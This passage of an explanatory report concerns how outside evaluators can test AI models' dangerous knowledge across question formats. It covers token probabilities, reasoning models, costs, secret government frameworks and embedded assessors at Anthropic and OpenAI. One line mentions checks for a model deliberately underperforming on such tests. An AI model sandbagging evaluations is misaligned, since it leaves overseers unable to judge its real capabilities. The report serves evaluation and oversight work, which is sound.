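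The report should give every score in all ten conditions, with its confidence interval, not just the winners in this table. It should also include the scoring formulas, the reasoning settings and how the company ran the model. NAAIMES warns that errors in the chat template or in the software that runs a model can lower its scores in ways that are hard to see from the totals. It recommends comparing a few early results with published ones to catch these errors.

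If every version had scored near chance in every condition, the company would have had much stronger evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. It would still have needed the checks for deliberate underperformance.

### Obstacles for outside evaluators

A developer can follow this protocol on its own models, but outsiders often can't see token probabilities. Hu and Levy report that when OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models in 2023, it already provided none for its chat models. They urge researchers to use open models, which is good advice for studying language but doesn't help anyone who has to test a particular closed model.

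An evaluator without access to probabilities can sometimes estimate them by asking for many replies. If a model gives "are" a probability of 8% and "is" 2%, 500 replies will contain about 40 of the first and 10 of the second. This doesn't work for longer answers. In Holtzman and colleagues' example, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16, so that exact answer would appear about once in nine million attempts. A better solution is for the company to run the evaluator's program and return only the scores, although the evaluator must then trust that the company ran it correctly.

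Reasoning models cause a different difficulty, because they may write thousands of words before they answer. The probability of an answer a to a question q depends on every line of reasoning r that the model might produce:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

An evaluator can't add up all the possible lines of reasoning, but can sample 20 of them and average the probability of the correct answer after each. A model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so most of these probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, and their average will be hardly more informative than counting how often the model gets the question right. Measuring the probability directly is more useful with the reasoning switched off, where it shows what the model can recall immediately.

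The document format may also not work as intended in a chat with a reasoning model. Given half a paragraph, the model may reason about what the user wants and so treat the text as a request. If the company hides the reasoning, an outsider can't see whether this happened. This is another reason to include the base version, which simply continues the text.

The protocol is fairly cheap to run, at least for short questions. It needs about 42,000 answers, of which about 7,000 involve reasoning. If each reasoning answer took 5,000 tokens at $25 per million (both figures are invented), those answers would cost less than $900 in total. Writing good questions costs far more. WMDP's questions and datasets cost $200,000. An evaluator who can afford only three conditions could choose lettered questions with worked examples, cloze questions with worked examples, and written answers after reasoning. These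 cover very different ways of answering, and the worked examples partly clarify what kind of answer is expected.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, and some of it is necessary, since publishing the questions could spread hazardous information or let future models train on them. But governments and companies also withhold their methods. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing the document or the measures that testers would use. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework called for more than one format. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least publish whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the full methods and results to government bodies that can check them.

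### What embedded assessors could check

Two companies have recently let outside assessors work much more closely with them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Unlike with METR's earlier review, Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

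In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessors inside a company could in principle learn how many formats the company tried before choosing one and whether the discarded scores were higher, which no published report would show them. They could also ask to run the base and helpful-only versions of the model and read the token probabilities. Because METR works with both companies, it could propose the same list of formats to each, which would give the first comparison of format gaps across two developers' leading models.

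The arrangements don't guarantee any of this. Access like an employee's may not include every version of a model, since companies restrict what their own staff can use. At OpenAI, a comparison of formats would have to fall within the agreed scope. Six people also have much else to examine, and METR's recent work has concentrated on long tasks. Researchers outside these organisations get no new access to the models, so they could not repeat the tests.
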